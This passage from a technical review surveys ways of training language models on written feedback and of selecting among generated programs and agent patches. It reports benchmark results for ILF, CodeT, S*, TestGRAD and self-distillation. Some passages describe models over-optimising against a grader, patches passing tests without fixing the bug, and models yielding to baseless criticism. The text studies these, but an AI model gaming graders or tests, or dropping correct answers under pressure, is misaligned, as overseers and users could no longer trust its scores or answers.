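| People | Finetuned CodeGen-Mono 6.1B | 36% | 68% |
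| People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 68% |
| People | GPT-4 | 32% | 65% |
| InstructGPT | InstructGPT, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

With human comments, three very different repair models gave results within four points of each other, so InstructGPT's poor result is more likely due to the comments than the repairs. A proper test would keep one repair model and change only the source of the comments. The appendix shows that ILF for code doesn't require a specially trained repair model. The tests had already removed the failed repairs from every training set, which makes GPT-4's lack of an advantage less surprising.

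These results describe models from 2022 and 2023. Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and model comments to narrow as models improved.

### Comparing the two studies

| | Summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that people commented on | One summary per post, good or bad | One failing program per task |
| Who gave the feedback | Paid annotators | Paid annotators |
| Who revised the outputs | FeedME, which also wrote the originals | CodeGen-Mono, finetuned on 44 human repairs |
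| Who selected the revisions | FeedME again, as InstructRM | Unit tests |
| Examples in the final training set | 5,000 | 78 |
| Measure | Win rate against annotators' summaries | Pass@1 |
| Without finetuning | 22.5% (FeedME) | 26% (CodeGen-Mono) |
| Finetuned on human-written outputs | 28.9% | 33% (repairs) or 22% (MBPP's solutions) |
| Finetuned with ILF | 31.3% | 36% |

The methods can be compared fairly within each study. In both, ILF did at least as well as training on outputs that people wrote for the same inputs. Its margin over the best human-written data was two or three points, so neither study shows a clear advantage, but together they make it plausible that revised model outputs are good training data.

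The sizes of the gains are not comparable, because a win rate depends on the competing summaries and on who is judging, while a pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are. The starting points also differ, since the researchers finetuned CodeGen-Mono but not FeedME.

The contrast between 78 and 5,000 examples also does not show that feedback on code is more efficient, because the tasks, models and measures differed too. Feedback on code might be more efficient, since a passing program is a much more reliable example than a summary selected by InstructRM.

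The code results don't show whether a model can judge its own work, because no model judged the repairs. InstructRM did only slightly better than a random pick, and ILF might do much worse on code with a judge of that quality. Researchers could check this by having a model select CodeGen-Mono's repairs without tests, training on its choices, and comparing the result with the 36%.

### Model-written tests and agreement between programs

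MBPP comes with tests, but someone who asks for a new program often has none. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had the model that wrote the programs write tests as well. Each test is an input with the output that the model expects. CodeT runs every program on every test, puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group, and scores each group:

score = programs in the group × tests they pass

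It then returns any program from the group with the highest score.

In the paper's example, three programs meant to square a number are run on five tests. Two programs pass the same three tests and score 2 × 3 = 6. The third passes four tests and scores 1 × 4 = 4, so CodeT returns one of the first two, although the third passed more tests. This could happen if the third program doubled the number instead of squaring it. It would pass two correct tests, which expect 4 for 2 and 0 for 0, and two faulty ones, which expect 6 for 3 and 2 for 1.

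CodeT assumes that the programs and tests are independent samples, and that wrong programs differ from one another, so they seldom form a large group by chance. The table shows its results with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. HumanEval contains 164 hand-written Python problems, and APPS and CodeContests contain problems from coding websites.

| Benchmark | Samples per problem | Random sample | CodeT | Oracle selection | Share of possible gain recovered |
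|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100 | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% | 42% |
| MBPP | 100 | 58.1% | 67.7% | 84.5% | 36% |
| APPS, introductory | 50 | 27.2% | 34.6% | 59.4% | 23% |
| APPS, interview | 50 | 5.1% | 8.1% | 23.0% | 17% |
| APPS, competition | 50 | 1.8% | 2.2% | 12.1% | 4% |
| CodeContests | 1,000 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 13.9% | 11% |

CodeT recovered much less of the possible gain on hard problems. This is probably because a model that can rarely solve a problem also has trouble predicting the right output for a test, and its few correct programs form a small group.

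The expected outputs that the model predicted still improved selection. The researchers also tried ignoring them, instead running the programs on the same inputs, grouping the programs by what they returned and choosing from the largest group. This reached 55.1% on HumanEval, against 65.8% for CodeT.

Researchers still use CodeT as a baseline. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) allowed it up to 500 tests per problem on an extended version of HumanEval, but only 100 on LiveCodeBench, where generating tests takes much more compute because the problems are longer.

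### How a wrong test misleads selection

A test so weak that every candidate passes it gives a selector no information. A test with the wrong expected output is worse, because it rejects correct programs and accepts programs that make the same mistake.

Suppose a model writes ten programs to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list. Four are correct, and six don't exclude zero and negative numbers. The model also writes ten tests. Seven use lists with only positive numbers, so all ten programs pass them. The other three include a zero, and two of these expect the wrong sum because the model made the same mistake when writing them. The faulty programs therefore pass nine tests, and the correct ones pass eight. CodeT multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, so the faulty group scores 6 × 9 = 54, the correct group scores 4 × 8 = 32, and CodeT returns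 a faulty program.

If only three of the ten programs had the fault, the faulty group would score 3 × 9 = 27 and the correct group 7 × 8 = 56. CodeT would then return a correct program even though it failed more of the tests. Agreement among programs can therefore make up for some wrong tests, but only if few of the programs share the misreading.

*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to discard tests that conflict with the consensus between programs and tests. This should remove isolated mistakes, but in the example with six faulty programs, it could discard the only correct test with a zero.

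### Inputs that tell two programs apart

Models have difficulty predicting what a program should return, so *S\** (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) runs the candidate programs and has a model compare their actual outputs. The model first proposes some inputs, and the system runs all the programs on them and groups those that return the same outputs. For each pair of groups, the system takes one program from each and asks the model for inputs on which the two would differ. It runs both programs on these inputs and shows the results to the model, which picks the better program. The system then returns a program from the group that wins most often.

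The input 0, 1, 2 and 3 would distinguish the two versions of the three-numbers program, since one returns 3 and the other 6. The model no longer has to work out either result from the code, but it still has to decide which one the task calls for. If it takes "lowest positive numbers" to include zero, it will choose the wrong program even when it is given both results. The number of comparisons is another drawback, since 16 programs that all behave differently form 120 pairs.

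Li and colleagues tested the full system on 511 LiveCodeBench problems. It generated 16 programs per problem, revised each up to twice using results from the problem's public tests, and then selected one. The models were current in 2024 and early 2025.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 40.9% | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Largest group among 16 programs | 46.6% | 75.8% | 81.6% |
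| One program, revised using public tests | 51.7% | 70.1% | 79.9% |
| S* | 61.3% | 85.7% | 85.3% |

These gains combine revision and selection, so they don't show how much the new selector contributed. They also depend partly on the public tests, which many real requests lack. GPT-4o mini did the revising for the reasoning models, so their results don't come from one model alone.

*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* generates inputs by fuzzing instead of with a language model. In fuzzing, software automatically produces many inputs and searches for ones that exercise new parts of the code. The method then groups the programs by behaviour and selects one without further model calls. Its results were comparable to or better than those of other recent methods, and it used a fraction of the time and tokens.

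### Choosing among patches from coding agents

A coding agent works on a whole repository and produces a patch, a set of edits meant to resolve a reported issue. Agents often write tests to check their patches, but *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) warns that if an agent misreads the issue, its tests can contain the same mistake as its patch.

The usual check on a new test is that it fails on the original code and passes on the code with the reference patch, a known correct fix. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that this check is far from enough. They had coding agents write tests for 619 issues in ten programming languages, then ran each set of tests on an average of 45 right patches and 89 wrong ones, as determined by the project's official tests. The last column of the table gives the share of issues where the agent's tests passed the usual check and also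 judged every patch correctly.

| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Issues with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The standard in the last column is strict, because one mistake among more than a hundred patches counts as failure and the researchers had removed the easiest issues. The acceptance rates are more troubling, because tests from GPT-5.6 Sol rejected half of the correct patches, although their false-positive rate was at most 11.4%.

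How much this hurts selection depends on how many patches in the pool are right. Suppose five of ten are right and GPT-5.6 Sol's average rates apply to each. Its tests would accept about 2.5 right patches and 0.6 wrong ones, so a random pick from the accepted patches would be right about 81% of the time. If only one of the ten were right, the tests would accept it half the time and would also accept about one wrong patch, so a random pick would be right only about a third of the time. In practice the errors also cluster, because one mistaken requirement in a test can cause every right patch to be rejected.

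Caddy, a web server, has a setting called default_bind that lists the network addresses the server uses. One issue reported that the server failed to start if the list had more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test for this issue passed the usual check, but it rejected a correct patch because the patch didn't give an error message when the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests required. It also accepted an incorrect patch because it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests checked. A selector that relied on this test would have chosen the incorrect patch over the correct one. The issue doesn't mention the order, though, so the official verdict on the incorrect patch is debatable.

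Tests are more useful for choosing among candidates when they are designed to tell them apart. In *TestGRAD*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected patches for SWE-bench Verified from four coding agents. A model reads the repository's existing tests, then adds, updates or deletes tests for up to eight rounds, stopping once at least one test passes on some patches and fails on others. A separate call to the model then uses the results to choose a patch. In one case, three attempts in a row checked for warning messages, which did not distinguish the patches. The next attempt inspected the structure of the generated document instead and found a difference.

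The table compares selectors, all of which use MiniMax-M2.7, on the same patches. Other systems generated the patches, so this is not self-selection.

| Selector | Issues resolved | Share of possible gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Best single agent, no selection | 79.2% | 0% |
| Model reads the patches without running them | 79.0% | −3% |
| Agentless, which writes tests from the issue | 80.4% | 15% |
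| TRAE, which also reads the source code | 80.6% | 18% |
| TestGRAD, choosing the patch that passes the most tests | 80.8% | 21% |
| TestGRAD | 84.2% | 64% |
| Oracle selection | 87.0% | 100% |

Choosing patches by counting passed tests recovered only a third as much of the possible gain as the full method. These counts can mislead because a wrong patch can pass many weak tests and a right one may fail an outdated test. Removing the repeated revisions hurt even more, and the system then resolved 75.0% of the issues, fewer than the best agent did alone. Adding two weaker agents to the pool raised the oracle's result to 88.0% but lowered TestGRAD's to 83.4%, so a pool with correct patches for more issues can still be harder to choose from.

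In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), however, selection by reading alone did better than selection by tests. The study compared ways to choose the best of 16 patches for the same benchmark. With patches from Qwen3-32B, selection by agent-written tests resolved 33.6% of the issues, and selection by an agent-written rubric, without running the patches, resolved 40.6%. With patches from Qwen3-Coder-30B, the figures were 49.0% and 54.2%. The two studies used different pools and models, and their results don't necessarily conflict. TestGRAD's result without revisions shows that poor tests can be worse than no selection, and a rubric written for the specific issue gives a reader more guidance than a general request for the best patch.

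*SWE-Master* (2026) trains a judge on real test reports. Given a patch, the changed files and the tests, the judge writes a simulated report and predicts the reward, so the system can rank patches without running them. The judge still relies on the tests, so any error in the tests remains.

Agreement between patches can also guide selection without tests. The system in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the text of patches from several systems and can combine parts of them. It solved 426 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 396 for the best single system and 443 for an oracle choosing among whole patches. The paper argues that ignoring test results also helps because, as developers train repair models to pass tests, more patches may pass without fixing the problem, and a selector that relies on tests would choose them.

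Some of what looks like agreement may reflect patch length. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) selects patches by how closely the model's internal activity matched across attempts. A rule that used only patch length resolved 46.7% of the issues on average, 1.5 percentage points fewer than that method. Agreement between patches can also mislead, as any vote can, when several attempts produce the same plausible but wrong fix, which *EGSS* (2026) calls a consensus error.

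## Other ways to learn from written feedback

ILF trains the final model on the revised summaries or programs, but not on the comments explaining what was wrong with the originals. Several newer methods use the comments differently.

### Three uses of one comment

A developer can convert a written comment into a number, use the comment to produce a better output for the model to imitate, or give the model the comment's text as an input during training. Each choice loses something, as the earlier comment on a Reddit summary shows. The annotator objected to the word "committed" and wanted the summary to mention the boyfriend's denial and his past lies.

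A judge could read the comment and turn it into a score, such as 4 out of 10 for the summary. Recent studies usually feed such scores into GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several outputs for a prompt, scores them and subtracts the group's average from each score. It then makes every token in an above-average output more likely and every token in a below-average one less likely. If the group's average is 6, the summary's 4 is below average, and GRPO penalises "committed" no more than the accurate words around it. Like a preference label, the score leaves out the reason for the judgment.

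ILF has a model rewrite the summary to remove "committed" and add the two facts, then trains on the rewrite. This gives the model a full example of a better summary, but the example doesn't show which words changed or why. The training data also leaves out the faulty summary and includes any new mistakes in the rewrite.

The method keeps the whole comment alongside the original summary. Requests for new summaries come without comments, so the method needs a way to apply what the model learned from earlier comments to these requests. It also depends on the model understanding the comments.

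Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, survey these methods and order them by how much they compress the feedback, from training on full critiques to training on preference labels. They note that the field has no formal guarantees, so it is unclear when richer feedback will make training more efficient.

### Comments that improve a grader

Researchers can also use expert comments to teach a cheaper model to grade, and so supply the training scores. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, designed this approach for work that experts can judge well but only in small amounts.

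In their main experiment, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and the same model served as the grader. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert. It wrote a critique of each story and then gave a score from 0 to 100. The version with rubrics works as follows:

1. The current writing model produces stories, and the expert critiques and scores some of them.
2. A strong model reads the expert's and the grader's assessments of ten stories and writes a rubric, which goes into the grader's prompt.
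3. The researchers generate 20 rubrics this way, compare the resulting grades with the expert's scores on 800 stories, and combine the best three.
4. The writing model trains against the grader for 50 steps.
5. The expert scores about 100 new stories. If its scores have not clearly fallen, training continues from step 4. Otherwise the process returns to step 1.

The comparison in step 3 measures how well the grader and the expert agree about stories written for the same prompt, so it avoids the problem Landesberg found with correlations across different prompts.

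Step 5 is meant to catch over-optimisation. The writing model gradually learns to produce features that the grader rewards and the expert doesn't, so the grader's scores keep rising while the expert's fall. This happened within a few hundred training steps when the grader had the expert's instructions but no feedback.

Ye and Benton measured success as the share of a performance gap recovered. This is similar to measuring selectors by the share of the possible gain, but the upper end of the gap is the score after training directly on the expert's scores.

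Direct training raised the expert's score by 39 points, so recovering 35% of the gap means a gain of about 14 points.

| How the grader learned from the expert | Expert samples | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's instructions only | Used only to check progress | 8% |
| Rubrics | About 3,000 | Up to 35% |
| Graded examples specific to each story prompt | About 5,000 | About 35% |
| Finetuning on critiques and scores, smallest version | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | About 80% |
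| Finetuning on critiques and scores, largest version | 20,000, then 10,000 per round | 100% |

The rubrics needed about a fiftieth as many expert samples as direct training. Most of those samples were used to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation, since each rubric was based on critiques of only ten stories. Scores barely improved after the first revision of the rubrics. Putting the same five graded examples into the grader's prompt for every story largely failed, because the writing model over-optimised against that grader even sooner.

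A grader finetuned on scores alone, with as much data as the largest version, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round. A grader finetuned on the comments alone did as well as one finetuned on both. The comments probably helped, but the score-only grader also gave its score without first writing out any reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

Claude Opus 4.1 both acted as the expert and judged the final stories, so the gains reflect its own opinion. Rubrics also didn't help a stronger grader. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and graded plans for AI safety experiments, rubrics recovered about 35% of the gap, while the expert's instructions alone recovered 39%. Finetuning the grader recovered the whole gap with a tenth of the expert samples. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between methods are uncertain.

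### Asking for an output that fits praise

A feedback-conditional policy is a model that learns to write outputs to match a given comment. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model on outputs paired with the comments they received. The comment goes before the prompt, and the model learns to produce the output that drew that comment. The faulty Reddit summary is therefore still useful, as an example of a summary that misdescribes the boyfriend and leaves out his denial. After training, the user puts a favourable comment before a new request, and the model writes an output to match it.

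Ideally, this training leads to the following probabilities, where ∝ means "proportional to":

P(output | prompt, comment) ∝ P(output | prompt) × P(comment | prompt, output)

Suppose a model writes summary A 80% of the time and summary B 20% of the time. Readers would call A "accurate and complete" 10% of the time and B 60% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.08 for A and 0.12 for B, so a model asked for an accurate and complete summary should write B 60% of the time (0.12 / 0.20).

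In a second stage, the model writes answers to fit positive comments and then receives new feedback on them. It trains on each answer paired with the new comment instead of the one the answer was written to fit. For example, if the model tries to write a clear answer but the new comment is that the reasoning is confused, it trains on that answer as an example of confused reasoning.

The researchers tested this on the 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the comments and also gave the scores for GRPO. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

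| Training | Five mathematics benchmarks | Three general reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Finetuning on correct answers only | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, first stage | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Finetuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Luo and colleagues argue that scores lose information. In their example, a judge might give 0.8 both to a correct but redundant response and to a compact one full of typos. This is true, but the loss matters only if the missing information would have improved the model. In mathematics, a score that separates right answers from wrong ones keeps most of the useful information. Training with comments and training with scores gave results within 0.3 points of each other, which is good evidence that comments can replace scores in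 training but not that they work better. A test on summaries or essays, which can be good or bad in many ways, would be more informative.

The method also relies partly on scores. The researchers chose answers for the first stage based on correctness and used GPT-5-nano's scores to collect the positive comments for the second.

Still, the model learned to use the comments. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it solved 68.5% when the comment described an accurate and clear answer, and 17.1% when the comment described an incoherent one. It also matched GRPO's accuracy but received lower scores from GPT-5-nano, which suggests it had adapted less to that judge's preferences. Writing the comments in the style of ordinary users instead of professional reviewers lowered mathematics accuracy by 2.5 points.

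Praise for conciseness started an unwanted cycle in which the model wrote shorter answers, those answers received praise for their brevity, and training on those pairs shortened the next answers further. Removing comments about length from the feedback stopped answers from getting shorter.

### Training towards the answer written after feedback

Models can often correct an output after reading a comment on it. Several methods from 2026 use self-distillation, which trains a model to respond the same way without the comment as it already does with it.

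Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do this without generating a revision. The model first answers normally. The system then adds the feedback to the prompt and recalculates the probability of each token in the original answer:

signal for a token = log [P(token | prompt, feedback, earlier tokens) / P(token | prompt, earlier tokens)]

Suppose the model gave "committed" a probability of 0.30 without the annotator's comment and 0.03 with it. The signal is log(0.03/0.30), or about −2.3, so training makes the word less likely. If "boyfriend" has a probability of 0.80 in both cases, its signal is zero and training doesn't push its probability up or down. The method makes the same comparison for other likely tokens at each position, so it can also make a better word more likely even if the model didn't choose it.

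Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on 131 LiveCodeBench problems, where the feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests. If another attempt had solved the problem, the system added that solution to the feedback.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| Finetuning on successful answers written after feedback | 42.7% |
| Self-distillation, token by token | 48.8% |

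The third row is close to ILF, so the table gives a fairly direct comparison between imitating a revision and using feedback to correct the original token by token. Token-by-token correction did better and needed half as many generated answers. But the models trained on the same problems they were evaluated on, with half of each problem's tests held back, so these figures don't measure skill on new problems.

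Part of the gain came from the added solutions. In shorter training runs, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages and test results alone, 42.6% with solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. The method requires a model that can use feedback well. It did only slightly better than GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models and worse with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, stay closer to ILF. The model answers, reads a critique and writes a second answer, and then trains to produce the second answer from the original prompt. The difference is that it also learns from revisions that fail:

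signal = reward of the revised answer − average reward of the first answers

If two of eight first answers are right, their average score is 0.25. A correct revision then gets a signal of 0.75, and an incorrect one gets −0.25. ILF would discard incorrect revisions. Comparing the revisions with one another would give no signal if all eight were right, even though most of the first answers were wrong.

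Song and colleagues also test one of ILF's simplifications. Scheurer and colleagues could not calculate q, the probability of getting each refinement, so they treated it as constant. Song and colleagues know the critique behind each revision, so they can calculate a similar correction. Including it made training unstable, even when they limited its size, and dropping it gave better results.

Their other method trains the model to predict the critique of its answer as well as to earn rewards. The table compares first answers from Llama-3.1-8B, produced without feedback during testing. The two writing benchmarks are scored from 1 to 10.

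| Benchmark | No training | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

When the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct, learning from revisions worked much less well on the logic puzzles and mathematics. This is stronger evidence than Luo and colleagues' near-tie that a verdict leaves out useful information. However, the critiques came from Qwen3-235B, a model nearly 30 times the size of the model being trained. Some of the advantage over GRPO may therefore reflect what the larger model knew about the problems, which GRPO's rewards could not convey.

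The form of the feedback matters too. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that self-distillation using critiques of individual solution steps outperformed GRPO by 16.1 points and self-distillation using a reference solution by 5.3. They explain that a reference solution usually takes a different route, so it pushes the model to change even its correct steps, while a critique of one step mainly affects the tokens where the reasoning failed. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) reports that reading a critique, but not the correct solution, made a model more likely to continue from its mistake with words such as "Wait" or "However", which often begin a correction.

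In most of these methods, the model that reads the feedback improves only as a side effect of training. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) also trains that model to use feedback better. With critiques that Qwen3-8B wrote itself, this raised average accuracy on science questions to 78.1%, compared with 74.9% for the method of Hübotter and colleagues.

Models can also learn from comments in ordinary conversations. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) apply token-by-token self-distillation to the message a user sends after an answer. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with a simulated user who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. After 50 exchanges, the trained Qwen3-4B's summaries were preferred to the original model's in over 85% of comparisons, and after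 200 exchanges in over 95%. The same model simulated the user and judged the summaries, so real readers might not notice as large a change.

Training on about 14,000 real conversations brought smaller gains. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, the test of instruction following, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. Many follow-up messages contain no feedback, but these did little harm. When a user received a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4, the signal was close to zero for every token of the email.

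### When the criticism is wrong

In another test by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 exchanges, and the model soon reversed what it had learned. This is helpful when tastes change, but the researchers acknowledge that the method does not distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards harmful behaviour, so it can learn from both.

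In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) measured how easily baseless criticism changes a model's answers. Their 8-billion-parameter model predicts the products of chemical reactions. After each answer, they told the model that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and compared the result with that of a neutral request to review the answer.

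| Stage of training | Accuracy after neutral request | Accuracy after "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuned on a larger model's reasoning | 28.0% | 24.3% |
| Then finetuned on its own correct answers | 38.3% | 34.2% |
| Then trained to prefer correct answers to wrong ones | 41.1% | 31.9% |

Accuracy fell even though most of the model's answers were wrong and the criticism was therefore usually justified. The last stage of training made the model more accurate but also more likely to abandon a right answer when criticized. Even a mild suggestion that there might be a problem lowered accuracy by 2.1 points after that stage, compared with 0.3 after the first.

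Criticism that gives reasons seems to be safer. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) tested different kinds of feedback on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2.

| Feedback | GPT-4 Turbo: wrong answers corrected | GPT-4 Turbo: right answers lost | GPT-5.2: wrong answers corrected | GPT-5.2: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" only | 81.8% | 30.6% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
| "Incorrect" with the benchmark's critique | 89.4% | 6.1% | 92.6% | 14.3% |
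| "Incorrect" with a critique written without the answer key | 84.7% | 10.2% | 91.4% | 27.1% |

When another model, GPT-4o, critiqued the reasoning without the answer key and without adding that the answer was incorrect, neither model abandoned a right answer. But GPT-4 Turbo also corrected hardly any of its wrong answers. The percentages of right answers lost are rough because GPT-4 Turbo started with only 49 right answers.

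Models also fail to act on good criticism. *Seq@K* (2026) describes a model that answered an off-topic question about making money from painting. The feedback was that it should have declined, but each revision suggested a different way to make money. On programming tasks, some models resubmitted their failed program unchanged.

These tests cover models that receive criticism while answering. In training, the effect of incorrect criticism depends on the method's checks. ILF for summaries offers little protection, because InstructRM scores how well a refinement follows the comment. If an annotator wrongly says that a date is incorrect, the refinement that changes the date would probably score highest. In ILF for code, unit tests can reject a repair that follows bad advice, and Song and colleagues' rewards serve the same purpose.

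Token-by-token self-distillation has no such check when feedback is the only signal. If a mistaken comment makes a correct word look less likely, training lowers that word's probability. Hübotter and colleagues tried adding GRPO's signal, which depends only on whether the answer was right. This helped the weakest model, which interpreted the feedback least reliably, but slightly hurt stronger ones.

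A mistaken comment teaches a feedback-conditional policy the wrong description of an output. Luo and colleagues require only that the feedback not be deceptive, and occasional errors may cancel out over many examples. But if the feedback consistently praised a fault, the model would learn to produce it when asked for praiseworthy work. A mistaken rule in a rubric could spread an error further, because it affects every story's grade. Ye and Benton's comparison with expert scores should catch a rule that misrepresents the expert's judgment, but not one that reflects the expert's own mistake.

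Models may be able to learn from written feedback even when some of it is bad. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, a 2026 study of AI agents, models wrote hints about their own failed attempts and trained on them. About a third of the hints were incorrect or empty, but the method still did slightly better than GRPO on simulated customer service tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model.

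## Whether judging is easier than generating

Self-selection rests on the premise that a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. Checking can be easier than generating, as in sudoku, where checking a finished grid takes far less work than solving it. But a language model judges an answer with the same knowledge and skills it used to write it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its answer did not give the right one on its first attempt.

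Judging may be easier than generating for different reasons in different kinds of work. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate factual, computational and aesthetic cases. A model may recognise a name that it can't recall, partly because a verdict takes one word while an answer takes a sequence of tokens, each of which can be wrong. For many computational problems, checking a solution takes fewer steps than finding one. A model may also prefer a better writer's prose to its own without being able to match it.

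### Three measures that can disagree

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them, but researchers measure it in different ways. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 80 are right. It then judges its own answers, accepting 72 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Finally, it rewrites the 18 answers it rejected and gets 40% of the rewrites right.

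| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at marking answers right or wrong | 72 right answers accepted and 10 wrong ones rejected | 82% |
| Gain from selection over a random pick | 72 of the 82 accepted answers are right (87.8%), against 80% | +7.8 points |
| Gain from revision | 72 accepted and 7.2 rewritten answers are right, against 80 | −0.8 points |

The same judge looks barely useful, quite useful or slightly harmful, depending on the measure. The 82% score is particularly easy to misread, because a judge that accepted everything would score 80%. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the best score a judge could get by always giving the same verdict, which leaves two points here.

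### Critique and revision, 2022 to 2023

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, and write critiques. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

To compare these skills, Saunders and colleagues sampled two answers to each question and used the model's verdicts to choose between them. This generally worked better than taking a single sample, except on tasks that the model could not do at all. They also tried choosing by the severity of the flaw identified in the model's written critique, with people or an answer key checking the critiques. On summaries, choosing by verdict worked better than choosing by critique, and the gap did not close with larger models. The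 models seemed to detect problems that they didn't put into words. The researchers also raise another possible explanation, that a model may recognise the style of a labeller whose answers tend to have flaws.

Only the larger models improved their summaries by revising them. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only if the model first sampled several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing several revisions without critiques and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well. The models had learned to judge from tens of thousands of human examples, so the study shows what such training can teach rather than what an ordinary instruction-tuned model can do unaided. According to the study, judging is also sometimes no easier than generating. Evaluating a plan for climate change, for example, may require answering hard economic questions, which in turn depend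 on predictions about the climate.

*Self-Refine* (2023) uses no additional training. One model writes an output, gives feedback on it and revises it, with a separate prompt for each step. It repeats the feedback and revision until it meets a stopping condition. The method can make a chat reply more engaging or a program faster.

Huang and colleagues tested a similar loop on questions with known answers. The model answered, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. In a second version, the researchers used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right.

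| Model and benchmark | First answer | After two rounds, no outside feedback | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on the answer key, which keeps the model from revising right answers. Without it, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K problems, and its revisions more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong one right. Some of the smaller drops in accuracy are uncertain because GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per benchmark, and 100 on HotpotQA.

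Huang and colleagues tried three prompts that asked models to review their own answers, and none raised the accuracy of Llama-2 or GPT-4-Turbo. After one round, Llama-2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt asked for serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it asked the model to verify the answer and explain. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. That is probably part of the cause, but a request to find problems also pushes a model to change its answer, so suggestibility contributes to the drop too.

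*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* also compares two forms of revision with simpler alternatives. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers to GSM8K reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The second comparison uses a task from *Self-Refine*, writing text that includes a list of given concepts. With that paper's prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the first prompt left out instructions that the feedback prompt contained. When the first prompt included them, a single call scored 81.8, and revising that output lowered the score to 75.1.

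### Choosing no better than at random?

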